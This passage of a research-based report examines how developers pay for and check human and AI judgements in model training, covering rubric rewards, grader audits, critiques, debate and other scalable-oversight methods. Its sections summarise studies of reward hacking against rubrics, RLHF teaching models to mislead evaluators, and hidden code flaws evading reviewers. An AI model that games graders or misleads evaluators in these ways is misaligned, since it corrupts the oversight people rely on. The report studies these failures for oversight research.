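Asking a second model does not solve the problem, because models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) looked at JEV's most confident mistakes in scoring work against rubrics. Three other AI graders repeated them 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the mistakes were independent. Part of this overlap may come from human raters following conventions that the rubrics did not state.

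RLTHF has the same weakness. The reward model exposes GPT-4o's occasional mistakes because those labels conflict with the pattern in the data. But if GPT-4o consistently prefers longer answers, the reward model learns that preference too, and the wrong labels look like the safest ones. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the safest-looking labels, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data and can reveal only a serious mismatch.

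A larger random check would catch more mistakes but cost more. When GPT-6 was at least 90% confident on RewardBench, it was wrong 3.5% of the time, so a person would have to review about 29 such verdicts to find one mistake. At the $1,671 estimated earlier for judging a legal memo, that is nearly $48,000 per mistake. Using random checks to estimate a grader's overall bias is more affordable.

### Why the saving is smaller than it looks

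If people label only 7% of the items, it is tempting to conclude that labelling costs fall by 93%. But the selected items are the hard ones. If each takes four times as long as the average item, the cost relative to labelling everything is

0.07 × 4 = 0.28

and the saving is 72%.

The multiple of four is an assumption, but a user study of medical text also found that selected examples take longer to label. In *An active learning-enabled annotation system for clinical named entity recognition*, people spent two hours marking medical terms in sentences. They finished about 660 randomly chosen sentences, but only about 240 that the software had selected as informative. The selected sentences were longer and people read them more slowly, so each took 2.75 times as long. At that multiple, labelling 7% of the items would save 81% of the labelling time, though some users in the study saved no time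 overall.

Hard items may also fail the checks more often, as the undecidable pairs in the Skywork project did. If selected items take four times as long to label and are half as likely to pass them, the saving falls to 44%.

The 118,000 legal-memo judgements would cost $197 million. Collecting only 7% of them would cost $14 million at the average price, or $55 million if each took four times as long as usual. Having a model label all the memos first would add only about $57,000, at the 48 cents each estimated earlier, so nearly all the remaining cost is lawyers' time.

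The share of items that need a person will probably rise above 7% as tasks get harder. When Li and colleagues tried their method on two new sets of problems, where JEV trailed GPT-6 by 14 percentage points, they had to hand off 74% of the pairs to match GPT-6's accuracy. If people had to judge that share, selection would save at most 26%, and less if the selected items took longer to judge than the rest.

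## The view that experts should write the standards and check the results

A developer can reuse a rubric for thousands of attempts, so supporters of this view want experts to judge fewer individual outputs and spend their time writing rubrics and checking that AI graders apply them correctly.

Rubrics also make training easier to inspect. A preference comparison records which output was preferred but not why, while a rubric's scores show which criteria an attempt failed. A developer can also change the standard by editing a line of the rubric. Anthropic's 16-principle constitution had the same advantage, but its principles were general, whereas a rubric usually covers a single task.

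### From a rubric to a training step

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a medical example in *Rubrics as Rewards*. A 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg has severe metabolic acidosis (his blood is too acidic), and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq) for a full correction, but the reference answer is to start with about 150 mEq because rapid correction is risky.

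The table shows a shortened rubric, with the weights the team used in training for essential, important and optional criteria and for pitfalls. The two attempts are invented. Attempt A correctly calculates 780 mEq and recommends giving all of it. Attempt B recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but doesn't show the calculation.

| Criterion | Weight | Grader's verdict on A | Grader's verdict on B |
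|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | 1.0 | Not met | Met |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Shows the steps that lead to 780 mEq | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | 0.7 | Met | Met |
| Notes that the values indicate severe acidosis | 0.3 | Met | Met |
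| Avoids recommending the full dose without a warning | 0.9 | Not met | Met |

The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the grader marks it as met and 0 if not. Attempt A gets 2.7 / 5.3 = 0.51, and attempt B gets 3.6 / 5.3 = 0.68.

Attempt A earns half the marks even though it recommends five times the reference dose. In a weighted sum, correct arithmetic can partly make up for an unsafe recommendation, so whoever sets the weights must decide which failures should outweigh everything else. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This produced the best results overall, but the single rating doesn't show how the grader balanced the criteria.

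For the training step, the model writes 16 attempts at the question and the grader scores each one. As with pass-or-fail tasks, the algorithm compares each score with the group's average. Here it also divides the difference by the standard deviation to get the attempt's advantage:

advantage = (r − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If the 16 rewards average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10, attempt A has an advantage of −0.9 and attempt B has an advantage of +0.8. Training therefore favours answers like B. Because a rubric gives partial credit, attempts that would all fail a pass/fail test can still get different scores, and the model can learn from those differences.

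### What a rubric costs per attempt

Suppose an expert paid $150 an hour spends ten hours writing a rubric, for a total of $1,500. If the developer uses the rubric for 64 attempts in each of five training runs, as in Erdil and colleagues' estimate, it costs $4.69 per attempt. Computing for the grader is extra. At the Qwen-3-32B prices used earlier, reading a legal memo and its source documents once costs about 1.5 cents, or 75 cents with a model 50 times as expensive. An expert who spends an hour judging each attempt directly costs $150 per attempt.

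Leaving out the computing, the break-even point is

hours to write the rubric / hours to judge one attempt = 10 / 1 = 10 attempts

The break-even point is the same for a specialist paid $300 an hour as for one paid $40, because the hourly rate cancels out. Harder tasks take longer to judge, which favours rubrics unless they take proportionally longer to write. At GDPval's average of 109 minutes per judgement, a rubric that takes ten hours to write breaks even by the sixth attempt. If an expert could judge an attempt in 15 minutes, the rubric would break even at the 40th.

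Most of the saving comes from reuse:

| How the developer uses a $1,500 rubric | Attempts graded | Cost per attempt, without computing |
|---|---|---|
| One run, 16 attempts | 16 | $94 |
| One run, 64 attempts | 64 | $23 |
| Five runs, 64 attempts each | 320 | $4.69 |
| Five runs, with two hours of expert revision before each run after the first | 320 | $8.44 |

Ten hours per task is a realistic figure for careful work. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark ExpertLongBench needed more than ten hours of expert time per task. Another, ResearchRubrics, took over 2,800 hours for about 2,600 criteria, or just over an hour per criterion. Rubrics can also take much less time. The annotators Dzieza interviewed often wrote a request, an ideal answer and a rubric in several hours.

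However, comparing rubrics with direct judgement of every attempt overstates their savings, because no developer would buy 1.6 million expert judgements when a reward model can predict most of them. At $1,500 each, 5,000 rubrics would cost $7.5 million, which is 97% less than the $240 million needed for experts to spend an hour on each attempt. But if 118,000 one-hour judgements were enough, the number of comparisons in Anthropic's 2022 chatbot project, they would cost $17.7 million, and rubrics would save a little over half of that.

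### Checking the grader against physicians

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), a test of how well models handle health conversations, uses this division of labour on a large scale. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to develop it. They wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, an average of nearly ten per conversation. OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 then checks which criteria an answer meets.

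OpenAI checked the grader by having physicians make the same decisions. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases. Each case pairs an answer with one criterion, and usually two physicians judged it.

OpenAI measured agreement with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For one type of verdict, such as "met", the F1 score is

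F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the times the grader correctly gave that verdict, FP the times it gave it wrongly, and FN the times it should have given it but didn't. Macro F1 is the average of the scores for "met" and "not met". Physicians marked 77% of cases as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, which means it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. In *MeditronFO* (2026), the newer open model Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 on the same data, against 0.672 for the physicians.

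This check covered only 34 criteria that recur across many conversations, such as whether an answer directs someone in an emergency to proper care. It did not cover the thousands of criteria written for individual conversations, and a grader that recognises a referral to an emergency room might still miss a wrong dose.

An audit can be much smaller. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians in China who had not helped write the rubrics checked the grading of 159 answers, three for each of 53 diseases or conditions. They could not see each other's verdicts or the AI grader's. The team scored each physician against the other two, and a fourth physician settled any disagreement between those two. The AI grader passed if its macro F1 was no lower than the bottom quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence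 interval included their average.

If each physician needed half an hour per answer at $150 an hour, this audit would cost about $36,000, the price of 24 rubrics. With only three answers per condition, the audit could detect a generally poor grader but not one that fails on a single disease. All the answers also came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and a grader can do worse on answers from a model trained against it.

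### Does training on rubrics work?

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in several ways using about 3,500 HealthBench conversations. They tested each version on 1,000 other conversations, using the physicians' rubrics.

| Training signal | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| AI grader's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| AI grader's rating, with a reference answer for comparison | 31.7% |
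| Model-written rubrics | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, based on reference answers | 35.9% |

Rubrics worked better than plain ratings, but physicians' rubrics worked no better than rubrics OpenAI's o3-mini wrote from reference answers. Much of the useful expertise seems to have been in the reference answers, since model-written rubrics created without them scored about the same as a reference answer with no rubric. A developer might therefore pay a physician to write one good answer and have a model turn it into a rubric.

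GPT-4o-mini both gave the rewards and scored the test, so some of the improvement may come from learning what that model tends to score highly. A separate science experiment mostly avoids this problem because it used multiple-choice questions. In that experiment, the best rubric method beat plain ratings by 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

The models did worse when the team used one fixed rubric for every prompt instead of a rubric specific to each question. The fixed rubric's criteria, such as "contains correct information", missed what each question specifically required.

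### One rubric for a narrow task

A single rubric can be enough when all the prompts ask for the same kind of work. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, trained a model at the investment company Vanguard to rewrite users' questions so that a search system finds better documents. Their method has four steps:

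1. Experts grade about 100 rewritten questions on a scale from 0 to 2 and explain their grades.
2. The developers turn the explanations into a rubric with four weighted criteria. For example, preserving what the user wants to know counts for 35%.
3. They check that an AI grader using the rubric ranks rewrites in the order the experts prefer, based on expert grades they had set aside.
4. They train the model on a combination of the rubric score and an automatic score for whether the search found the answer.

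The team trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 79,000 questions and tested it on 9,000. They measured how often a passage containing the answer was among the first three results.

| Reward | Answer in the first three results | Groups of eight attempts with different rewards |
|---|---|---|
| None (original question, no rewriting) | 71.9% | – |
| Pass or fail | 68.0% | 6.5% |
| Detailed automatic score | 71.9% | 41.4% |
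| Detailed automatic score and expert rubric | 73.6–74.0% | 44–45% |

The rubric improved the result by about two percentage points under all three weightings the team tried, and two AI judges not used in training also preferred the answers. Bansal and colleagues emphasise a larger gain of six points, but that is relative to a pass-or-fail reward, which made the model worse than leaving the question alone. The detailed automatic score also accounts for nearly all of the increase in groups the model could learn from.

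If grading and explaining took ten minutes per example at $150 an hour, the expert work would cost $2,500, or about three cents per training question. That is very cheap, but the evidence for finance is indirect because the experiment used Natural Questions, a public set of general-knowledge questions with known answers, rather than financial documents. It shows that a small amount of human judgement can guide training on a narrow task, but not that 100 examples can capture what a financial specialist knows.

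### Qualities that are hard to write down

Lawyers may recognise a persuasive brief without being able to list what makes it persuasive. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much a rubric misses in such cases. They took 30 legal tasks from a benchmark built by the legal AI company Harvey and had Claude Opus 4.6 produce work for each task at three intended levels of quality. Practising lawyers then made 1,530 pairwise comparisons and gave 1,539 scores using Harvey's rubrics, which other lawyers had written.

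The team measured how well each method recovered the intended order, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. Comparisons scored 0.91 on average and rubrics scored 0.15, and comparisons took less than half the time. The gap was smaller for individual judgements, where a single comparison matched the intended order 67% of the time, against 54% for rubric scores. Combining the comparisons made them much more accurate.

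This is a serious problem for rubrics in law, where direct judgement is expensive and rubrics would otherwise save a lot. These rubrics may have been unusually weak, though. Harvey compiled the benchmark in 2024, so the criteria may target mistakes that a 2026 model rarely makes, and all three versions would then get similar scores. The researchers also set the intended order themselves, although a lawyer with over 30 years of experience found the differences realistic.

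Replacing rubrics with AI comparisons would not solve the problem. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, reports that GPT-5.4 scored 0.20 with rubrics and 0.38 with comparisons on the same tasks, far below the lawyers' 0.91. It is more practical to have lawyers rank a few attempts before training and check whether the rubric ranks them the same way, as the Vanguard team did. If it doesn't, the developer needs a better rubric or has to keep paying for comparisons.

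Even a good rubric becomes less informative as the model improves. Chen and colleagues note that criteria marked only as met or not met can separate poor work from acceptable work but are much less useful for separating good work from excellent work.

### How models exploit written criteria

During training, a model can learn to get credit for criteria it hasn't met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this at Scale AI by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with two different graders. Every 25 steps, they counted the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met but that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected.

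With the weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, the share of wrongly credited criteria rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Both graders made similar mistakes. They often gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or mentioned the right topic without making the required point.

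The rubrics caused a second problem, which a better grader did not solve. The panel compared the model trained with the stronger medical grader against the original model. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for accuracy and 2.91 points lower for conciseness.

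The cause may be that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, while less than 9% depended on its being correct or leaving something out. A model can raise its score by adding facts, warnings and headings, and it loses little if some of the facts are wrong. An automated process wrote these rubrics, but physicians' rubrics also mostly reward including something, which accounts for 76% of the weight in HealthBench. The panel consisted of AI models, so the experiment doesn't show what physicians would have preferred.

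Several methods try to limit this kind of exploitation:

- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the model never trains on exactly the same rubric twice.
- *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in a rubric and repairs them before training starts.
- *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria during training in response to the model's mistakes, while keeping the original requirements.

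These methods automate part of the revision, but a model that revises a rubric can overlook the same omissions as the model that wrote it. An expert who reads a sample of high-scoring answers may notice that they have become long and careless. The table above includes two expert hours of revision before each later run, which nearly doubles the cost per attempt but still leaves it below $10.

### When models write the rubrics

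If models can write rubrics as well as experts, the $1,500 expense disappears. Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Compute as Teacher*, tested model-written rubrics on HealthBench with three small models: Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. The model in training writes eight answers to a question. A frozen copy of the original model combines these into one improved answer, then writes at least five yes-or-no criteria that describe it. GPT-4o checks each of the eight answers against the criteria, and the share of criteria an answer meets is its reward.

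Training on the self-written rubrics, which used no criteria or reference answers from physicians, raised scores by up to 30% relative to the original model. Training on physicians' rubrics instead produced similar results for two of the three models.

The method still relied on an outside grader, GPT-4o, which is more capable than the small models it graded. A company training a frontier model may have no stronger grader to use. GPT-4o also marked the final test, so the models may have learned what it tends to accept. The gains stopped once the eight answers became so alike that combining them no longer produced anything better. A criterion based on a model's own answers is also unlikely to contain medical knowledge that the model lacks.

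*RubricBench* is much less favourable to self-written rubrics. For this benchmark, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of outputs where the worse one is often longer, better formatted or more confident. They had AI graders choose the better output using either rubrics the graders wrote themselves or rubrics written by people.

| AI grader | Accuracy with its own rubrics | Accuracy with human rubrics |
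|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57.8% | 84.9% |

Generating more rubrics or refining them repeatedly did not close the gap. Models tended to miss requirements that the prompt left unstated. In one example, a user asks what the savings on 120,000 will be after 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires asking the user for the rate. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so it rewards assuming 3% and penalises asking.

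The two results are compatible because the studies tested different things. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose pairs in which appearances mislead, whereas *Compute as Teacher* measured average improvement on ordinary health conversations. A rubric can be good enough to improve a small model on average and still miss the cases where a mistake matters most.

Models are also getting better at writing rubrics. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a method that learns criteria from pairs of outputs that are hard to tell apart. On RubricBench, the method reduced the gap between model-written and human rubrics from 24.1 percentage points to 0.3. Human rubrics remained better on safety, where the important distinctions, such as when a model should refuse, are rare.

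If these results hold for larger models, experts won't need to write most criteria. They will still need to supply what good criteria depend on, such as reference answers for problems the model can't solve and decisions about when it should refuse, ask for more information or call a request impossible. Someone also has to check whether the model-written rubrics worked. Jayalath and colleagues could compare them with physicians' rubrics only because they had set aside 500 conversations with physicians' rubrics for testing. At $1,500 each, those 500 rubrics would cost $750,000, and rubrics for the other 4,500 conversations would cost $6.75 million.

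### A final test by experts

The training reward can't show whether training succeeded, because the model learns to increase it either way. In the Scale AI experiment, the weaker grader's scores kept rising until around the end of training, but the medical model's score on HealthBench peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A developer that watched only the reward would have trained too long and released a worse model.

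Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside grader. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the best score from the panel. Developers can use it to help decide when to stop training, but not to detect that the rubric itself rewards the wrong things.

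For that, the developer can have experts compare outputs from the new and old models without seeing the rubrics or knowing which model wrote which. The experts should be people who did not write the rubrics, since those who did might look for the qualities they had listed. About 385 comparisons are enough to estimate, to within five percentage points, how often experts prefer the new model. They would cost $33,000 at GDPval's $86 per judgement, or $643,000 at the $1,671 estimated for a legal memo. Even the higher figure is less than 1% of the $197 million estimated earlier for a full training set of such judgements.

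A developer that can't afford new comparisons can use an existing test with expert-written rubrics, but it has to choose carefully. Some researchers now train on HealthBench conversations, which makes the rest of HealthBench a weaker test of their models. A newer version, HealthBench Professional, contains 525 cases based on clinicians' own questions. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), its scoring adjusts for answer length, so a model gains less by writing more.

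The grader also has to stay the same from one test to the next. *MeditronFO* reports that one of OpenAI's models scored 6.4 points lower on one part of HealthBench, and higher on others, when graded by Gemma-4-31B instead of GPT-4.1. A developer that changed graders between two versions of its model could easily mistake a difference of that size for progress.

An expert's preference alone doesn't show which criterion was at fault. If the experts also explain their choice in a sentence or two, as they did at Vanguard, the developer can use the explanations to correct the rubrics before the next run.

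## The view that the limit is what people can judge

A final test by experts works only if the experts can tell which output is better. Jan Leike, who worked on this problem at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, argues that on some tasks they won't be able to, however much a developer pays them. In a 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he said that developers can still "just pay a bunch of humans" for most judgements, but that this will eventually stop working. If evaluators keep missing a kind of flaw, the model learns to produce work that looks right but contains that flaw.

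Whether more money helps depends on the task:

- Comparing two summaries of a short Reddit post is cheap, and almost any careful reader can do it.
- Checking a legal memo against its sources is possible but expensive, because it takes a lawyer several hours.
- Finding a subtle security hole that a capable model has hidden in a large program may be beyond unaided people. If every reviewer misses it, paying for more reviewers changes nothing.

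It is often hard to tell whether a judgement is impossible for people or only expensive. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed code containing planted bugs. They could run the code and typically took about 50 minutes, yet they caught far fewer bugs than a model. The team attributed this mainly to short reviews, then to gaps in the contractors' knowledge, and last to the difficulty of the bugs. Money could fix the first two causes, and the team thought some people could surely beat the model.

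Training can also make the same task harder to judge. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that RLHF raised people's approval of a model's programs by 14.3% but barely made the programs more correct. Evaluators misjudged 31.3% of the programs before this training and 45.7% afterwards.

Leike's remedy, having AI help the evaluator, assumes that checking work is easier than producing it. If so, checking the assistant's help should be easier still, and a second assistant could help with that. According to a textbook by the French AI safety centre CeSIA, the approach works best when people can split the task into parts.

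### Written critiques

In the simplest version, a model lists possible flaws in an output, and a person checks each one before giving a verdict. The person spends less time searching for flaws but more time checking them, including some that turn out not to exist.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested this at OpenAI by asking people to find flaws in summaries of long passages. Some worked alone, and others saw eight critiques written by a model. When a summary's writer had deliberately planted a flaw, people found it 27% of the time alone and 45% with the critiques. Those with critiques worked only slightly longer, because they had more flaws to write up.

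Two years later, McAleese and colleagues trained a specialised critic, CriticGPT. Contractors inserted bugs into code from ChatGPT, described each bug, and rated critiques of the altered code. The developers then used RLHF to train the critic on those ratings. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than contractors alone, though no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did alone.

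CriticGPT also found problems in existing training data. When it flagged a fault in an answer that an annotator had rated "flawless", a contractor agreed in 24% of cases that the fault was serious. Without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The 24% covers only flagged answers, so the share of bad labels in the whole dataset was lower.

Finding more flaws doesn't guarantee better judgments. Leike described a follow-up in which people judged whether a program was correct without running it, and he called the result a resounding "maybe". People with a critic did better on average, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

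### Splitting the task into parts

An assistant can also break one judgement into several smaller ones. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tried this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. Their assistant divides a sentence into separate factual claims, searches the web for evidence on each, quotes what it finds, explains its reasoning and rates the claims. A person then uses some or all of this to decide whether the sentence is accurate.

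| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person, unaided | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people, unaided | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with unaided people rating the 280 sentences it was least sure of | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's search results and quotes | 91.3% |

People rated about 25 sentences an hour, and the team used an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. At that rate, unaided people would need about 420 hours to rate every sentence, or 61 hours to rate just the 280 hard ones.

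People relied on the assistant too much when they saw its verdicts, explanations and confidence as well as search results and quotes. As they gained practice, even the search results and quotes stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate. A developer therefore has to keep testing whether its assistant still helps.

Some legal work is already divided into parts. Before a court issues a default judgment, a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit, a reviewer must check a list of requirements, such as proof that the defendant agreed to the debt. According to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an AI assistant that cited evidence for each requirement raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut their time by 25.9%.

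The same percentage saving would lower the estimated cost of judging a legal memo from $1,671 to about $1,240. But each of these checks took less than a minute on average, and a memo can reach the wrong conclusion even if it cites every fact correctly.

### Judging each step of the reasoning

In step-by-step supervision, people mark the model's reasoning as well as its result. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), annotators read solutions to mathematics problems and labelled each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous cases. The dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Developers use such labels to train a process reward model, which scores individual steps.

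These labels show the model where a solution went wrong, and they can catch a right answer that rests on bad reasoning. They also take much more human work than checking final answers, which software can do with an answer key. PRM800K has nearly 11 labels per solution, and if each label took 30 seconds, the dataset would have needed about 6,700 hours. Annotators also had to read closely, because the team avoided solutions with obvious errors, where labels teach the model less.

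Developers soon found ways to do without the annotators. In one method described in *MM-PRM* (2025), a model completes the solution many times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of completions that reach the right answer. If 12 of 16 do, the step scores 0.75. The method requires a known answer, which a legal memo doesn't have. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) cites newer work that trains step-level checkers using formal verification tools. It adds that when an AI agent carries out a task, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct.

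People also struggle to judge agents' steps. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), trained annotators looked for errors in 50 failed runs averaging 27 steps each, and agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.538). *PRO-Step* (2026) instead had a model label the steps of a system that searches for information and answers questions. The researchers labelled 50 runs by hand and agreed with the model on 84% of steps. Agreement was high for final answers (a kappa of 0.82) but barely above chance for reasoning steps (0.12), which a check of the final answer can't cover.

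### Debate between two models

In a debate, two models defend opposite answers and attack each other's arguments, and a person decides which is right. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little the judge might need to read. One debater writes out every step of a long computation. The other points to a step that doesn't follow, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation with s steps, the judge reads at most

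log₂(s) + 3

bits. The logarithm is the number of bits needed to identify the disputed step, and the other three bits are the step's result and its two inputs. A computation with about a million steps requires 23 bits, and doubling its length adds only one.

Few professional arguments consist of steps this simple. The proof also assumes that an honest debater can always find the error, but a dishonest one might write an argument so tangled that nobody can say where it fails. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes repeatedly splitting such arguments into smaller steps while asking people few questions.

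Early experiments with debate gave mixed results, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Short debates in 2022 did not help people answer questions about a text. A 2023 experiment found that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. A 2024 study with AI judges found no consistent benefit when there was no hidden text.

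Carro and colleagues tested debate on people without hiding any text from them. Across five experiments, 507 people judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half of the people started with a false belief about the topic. In the main experiment, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another experiment, people questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one statement, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

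People were still unreliable after a debate, since guessing would be right half the time. Combining several people's votes and giving more weight to confident ones raised accuracy to 65.3%. Having people discuss the debate for 3 to 10 minutes didn't raise it further, so a developer would do better to collect independent votes than to pay for discussion. The debates had at most 600 words, which take two to three minutes to read. A debate about a long memo would take much longer to follow.

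### Better answers that take longer

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, measured time as well as accuracy. Their 32 annotators, all university graduates, worked on hard multiple-choice questions from Chinese school mathematics exams. They answered some questions alone and others after comparing two worked solutions from the model Qwen2.5-72B. The costs below assume $150 an hour, the rate used in earlier examples.

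| | Alone | With two AI solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 43.75% | 68.75% |
| Minutes per question | 23.23 | 25.41 |
| Cost per question | $58 | $64 |
| Cost per correct answer | $133 | $92 |

Reading the solutions made each question take 9% longer, but the cost per correct answer fell by 30%. But the developer can't tell which answers are correct, so nearly a third of the labels it buys would still be wrong. The AI's own solutions were right 63% of the time, so people added only about five percentage points, at $64 per question. That gain is uncertain, because the reported percentages suggest that each human figure comes from just 64 answers.

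On an English reading test, the same kind of help raised accuracy from 34% to 67% and cut the time from 22 minutes to 17. The AI alone scored 66%. Wen and colleagues also had people judge AI critiques of the solutions, then critiques of those critiques. On the mathematics questions, accuracy rose to 70% when people judged the critiques and fell to 66% when they judged the critiques of critiques.

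Other studies have found that helping people can change how fast they work without improving their judgement. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), annotators with AI suggestions were no faster than those without, and some were slower, perhaps because they also had to rate the suggestions. Better displays seem to save time. The eight participants in *AgentGUI* (2026) took 90 seconds instead of 145 to answer a question about what an AI agent had done.

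Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster with it, so a developer that measured only time would have counted it as a success. But the participants' verdicts were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

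### Is checking easier than producing?

The GDPval experts took only about a quarter as long to judge a piece of work as to do it, which supports the premise. Wen and colleagues' results on mathematics questions support it only in part. People were more accurate when comparing two solutions than when solving the problem themselves, but they took slightly longer.

Rejecting work is also easier than approving it. One confirmed bug is enough to reject a program, but approving it requires confidence that no serious bug remains. A critic can point to a bug, but if it finds none, it may have missed one. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models could recognise flawed answers better than they could explain the flaws.

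Some tasks are at least as hard to check as to do. A model can forecast inflation for 2030 in seconds. An evaluator can check the sources and arithmetic, but has to redo the analysis or wait until 2030 to judge whether the forecast is good. A ten-year plan for a hospital may look sensible at every step and still fail because two departments need the same staff in the same year. Reviewing the plan in parts would make that conflict harder to notice.

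Experts may not check something even when they could. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of research papers, and some of the reviews pointed out faults in the papers' code. One scientist wrote that reading code regularly would take too much time. Another had an AI tool, Claude Code, check the claims, and others admitted that they had not gone through the code.

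### Helpers that mislead

An assistant can persuade the evaluator to accept a mistake. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that someone "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which would defeat the purpose of having a person there.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, measured how well people resist a chatbot's wrong answers. They had 192 people answer questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language while consulting a chatbot that was right on three questions out of four. People spent about seven minutes on each question and were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting the chatbot's first answer. Reading arguments for both answers beforehand helped people when the chatbot was wrong, but did not significantly improve accuracy overall.

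In a second study, people researched an AI's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a more encouraging experiment from 2022, in which people using a chatbot had done better than either the chatbot or people alone. They concluded that the participants had probably known some answers that the model got wrong, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

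How well people catch mistakes also depends on the kind of mistake. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked AI suggestions that contained errors. When spotting the error required understanding the concepts behind the labelling rules, they got it right only 31% of the time.

Having a second model argue the other side may help judges reject wrong answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a Gemini model acting as judge accepted 18.3% of wrong answers after hearing one adviser and 8.3% after a debate. It is unknown whether people would benefit as much.

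### What proponents reply

Leike believes that in academic research, including research on making AI safe, checking work is easier than doing it, but he does not claim this is always true. When an audience member challenged the premise during his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he replied that what matters is whether it holds for the tasks people care about. In an earlier essay, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he proposed that AI do most of the safety research while people concentrate on evaluating it.

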